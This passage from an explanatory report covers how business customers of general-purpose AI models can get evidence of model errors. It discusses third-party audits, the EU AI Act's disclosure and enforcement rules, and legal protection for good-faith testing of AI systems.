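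To reduce these risks, Casper and colleagues suggest that a provider could run an auditor's analysis on its own servers without releasing the weights, or admit auditors to a secure room, as nuclear facilities do for international inspectors. They acknowledge that nobody has designed an interface that is both secure and flexible enough. Such arrangements also wouldn't work for thousands of small customers, so it would be more practical for a few independent auditors to get deep access and publish error rates that every customer could use.

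### What the law requires providers to disclose

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give information to firms that build on them, according to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*. Article 53 describes this as information that helps those firms understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A customer could argue that this includes a blind spot the provider knows about, but the wording doesn't give customers a clear right to the provider's internal test results. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content, which may show that a language or subject is missing.

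The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require corrections, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Rules for some high-risk uses of AI will apply only from December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

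Firms that build on a model can now complain to the AI Office if they think its provider has fallen short on, for example, technical documentation. The Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) also describes a separate complaint tool that anyone can use. These channels could help a customer whose provider refuses to provide required information. A complaint that a model mislabels certain reviews would probably be harder to bring, because an error isn't in itself a breach of the duty to inform.

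Charnock and colleagues report that the Act's code of practice for these providers calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but doesn't define "appropriate". Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, ranging from queries with minimal information to full access with comprehensive documentation. These evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, so customers would benefit only if the published results also covered ordinary errors.

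Some American rules place the burden on the customer instead. New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, according to Cen and Alur. In some circumstances the auditor can use data from other employers, so a small firm doesn't have to collect enough of its own. Since June 2026, judges in New York State's courts have been able to adopt a rule requiring lawyers to understand the "capabilities and limitations" of their AI tools. Williams points out that most of the evidence lawyers would need for this doesn't exist.

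### Permission to test

The provider's terms may restrict the testing a customer needs to gather the evidence. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, leading companies' terms prohibit outside research on safety and trustworthiness, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Researchers who break these terms risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. A shop that counts wrong labels on its own reviews is unlikely to face either, but an auditor who sends thousands of strange inputs might, because such traffic can resemble an attack or an attempt to copy the model.

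In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish people who test AI systems in good faith. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to create one by law. The US Copyright Office declined to exempt such testing from a law against breaking technical protections, partly because it thought the law didn't apply to common testing methods. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* concludes that researchers still lack clear legal protection.

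Companies can also offer protection voluntarily. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, published a standard promise for AI research (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). It covers only the systems of the company that adopts it. If the shop adopted the promise, outsiders could test the shop's product, but the shop could not authorise them to test the provider's underlying model.

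A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for that permission in its contract. The contract could also require the provider to supply logprobs, keep the model unchanged during an audit, and disclose known failures on inputs like the customer's. Smaller customers will usually have to accept the standard terms, but they can compare providers on these points before choosing.
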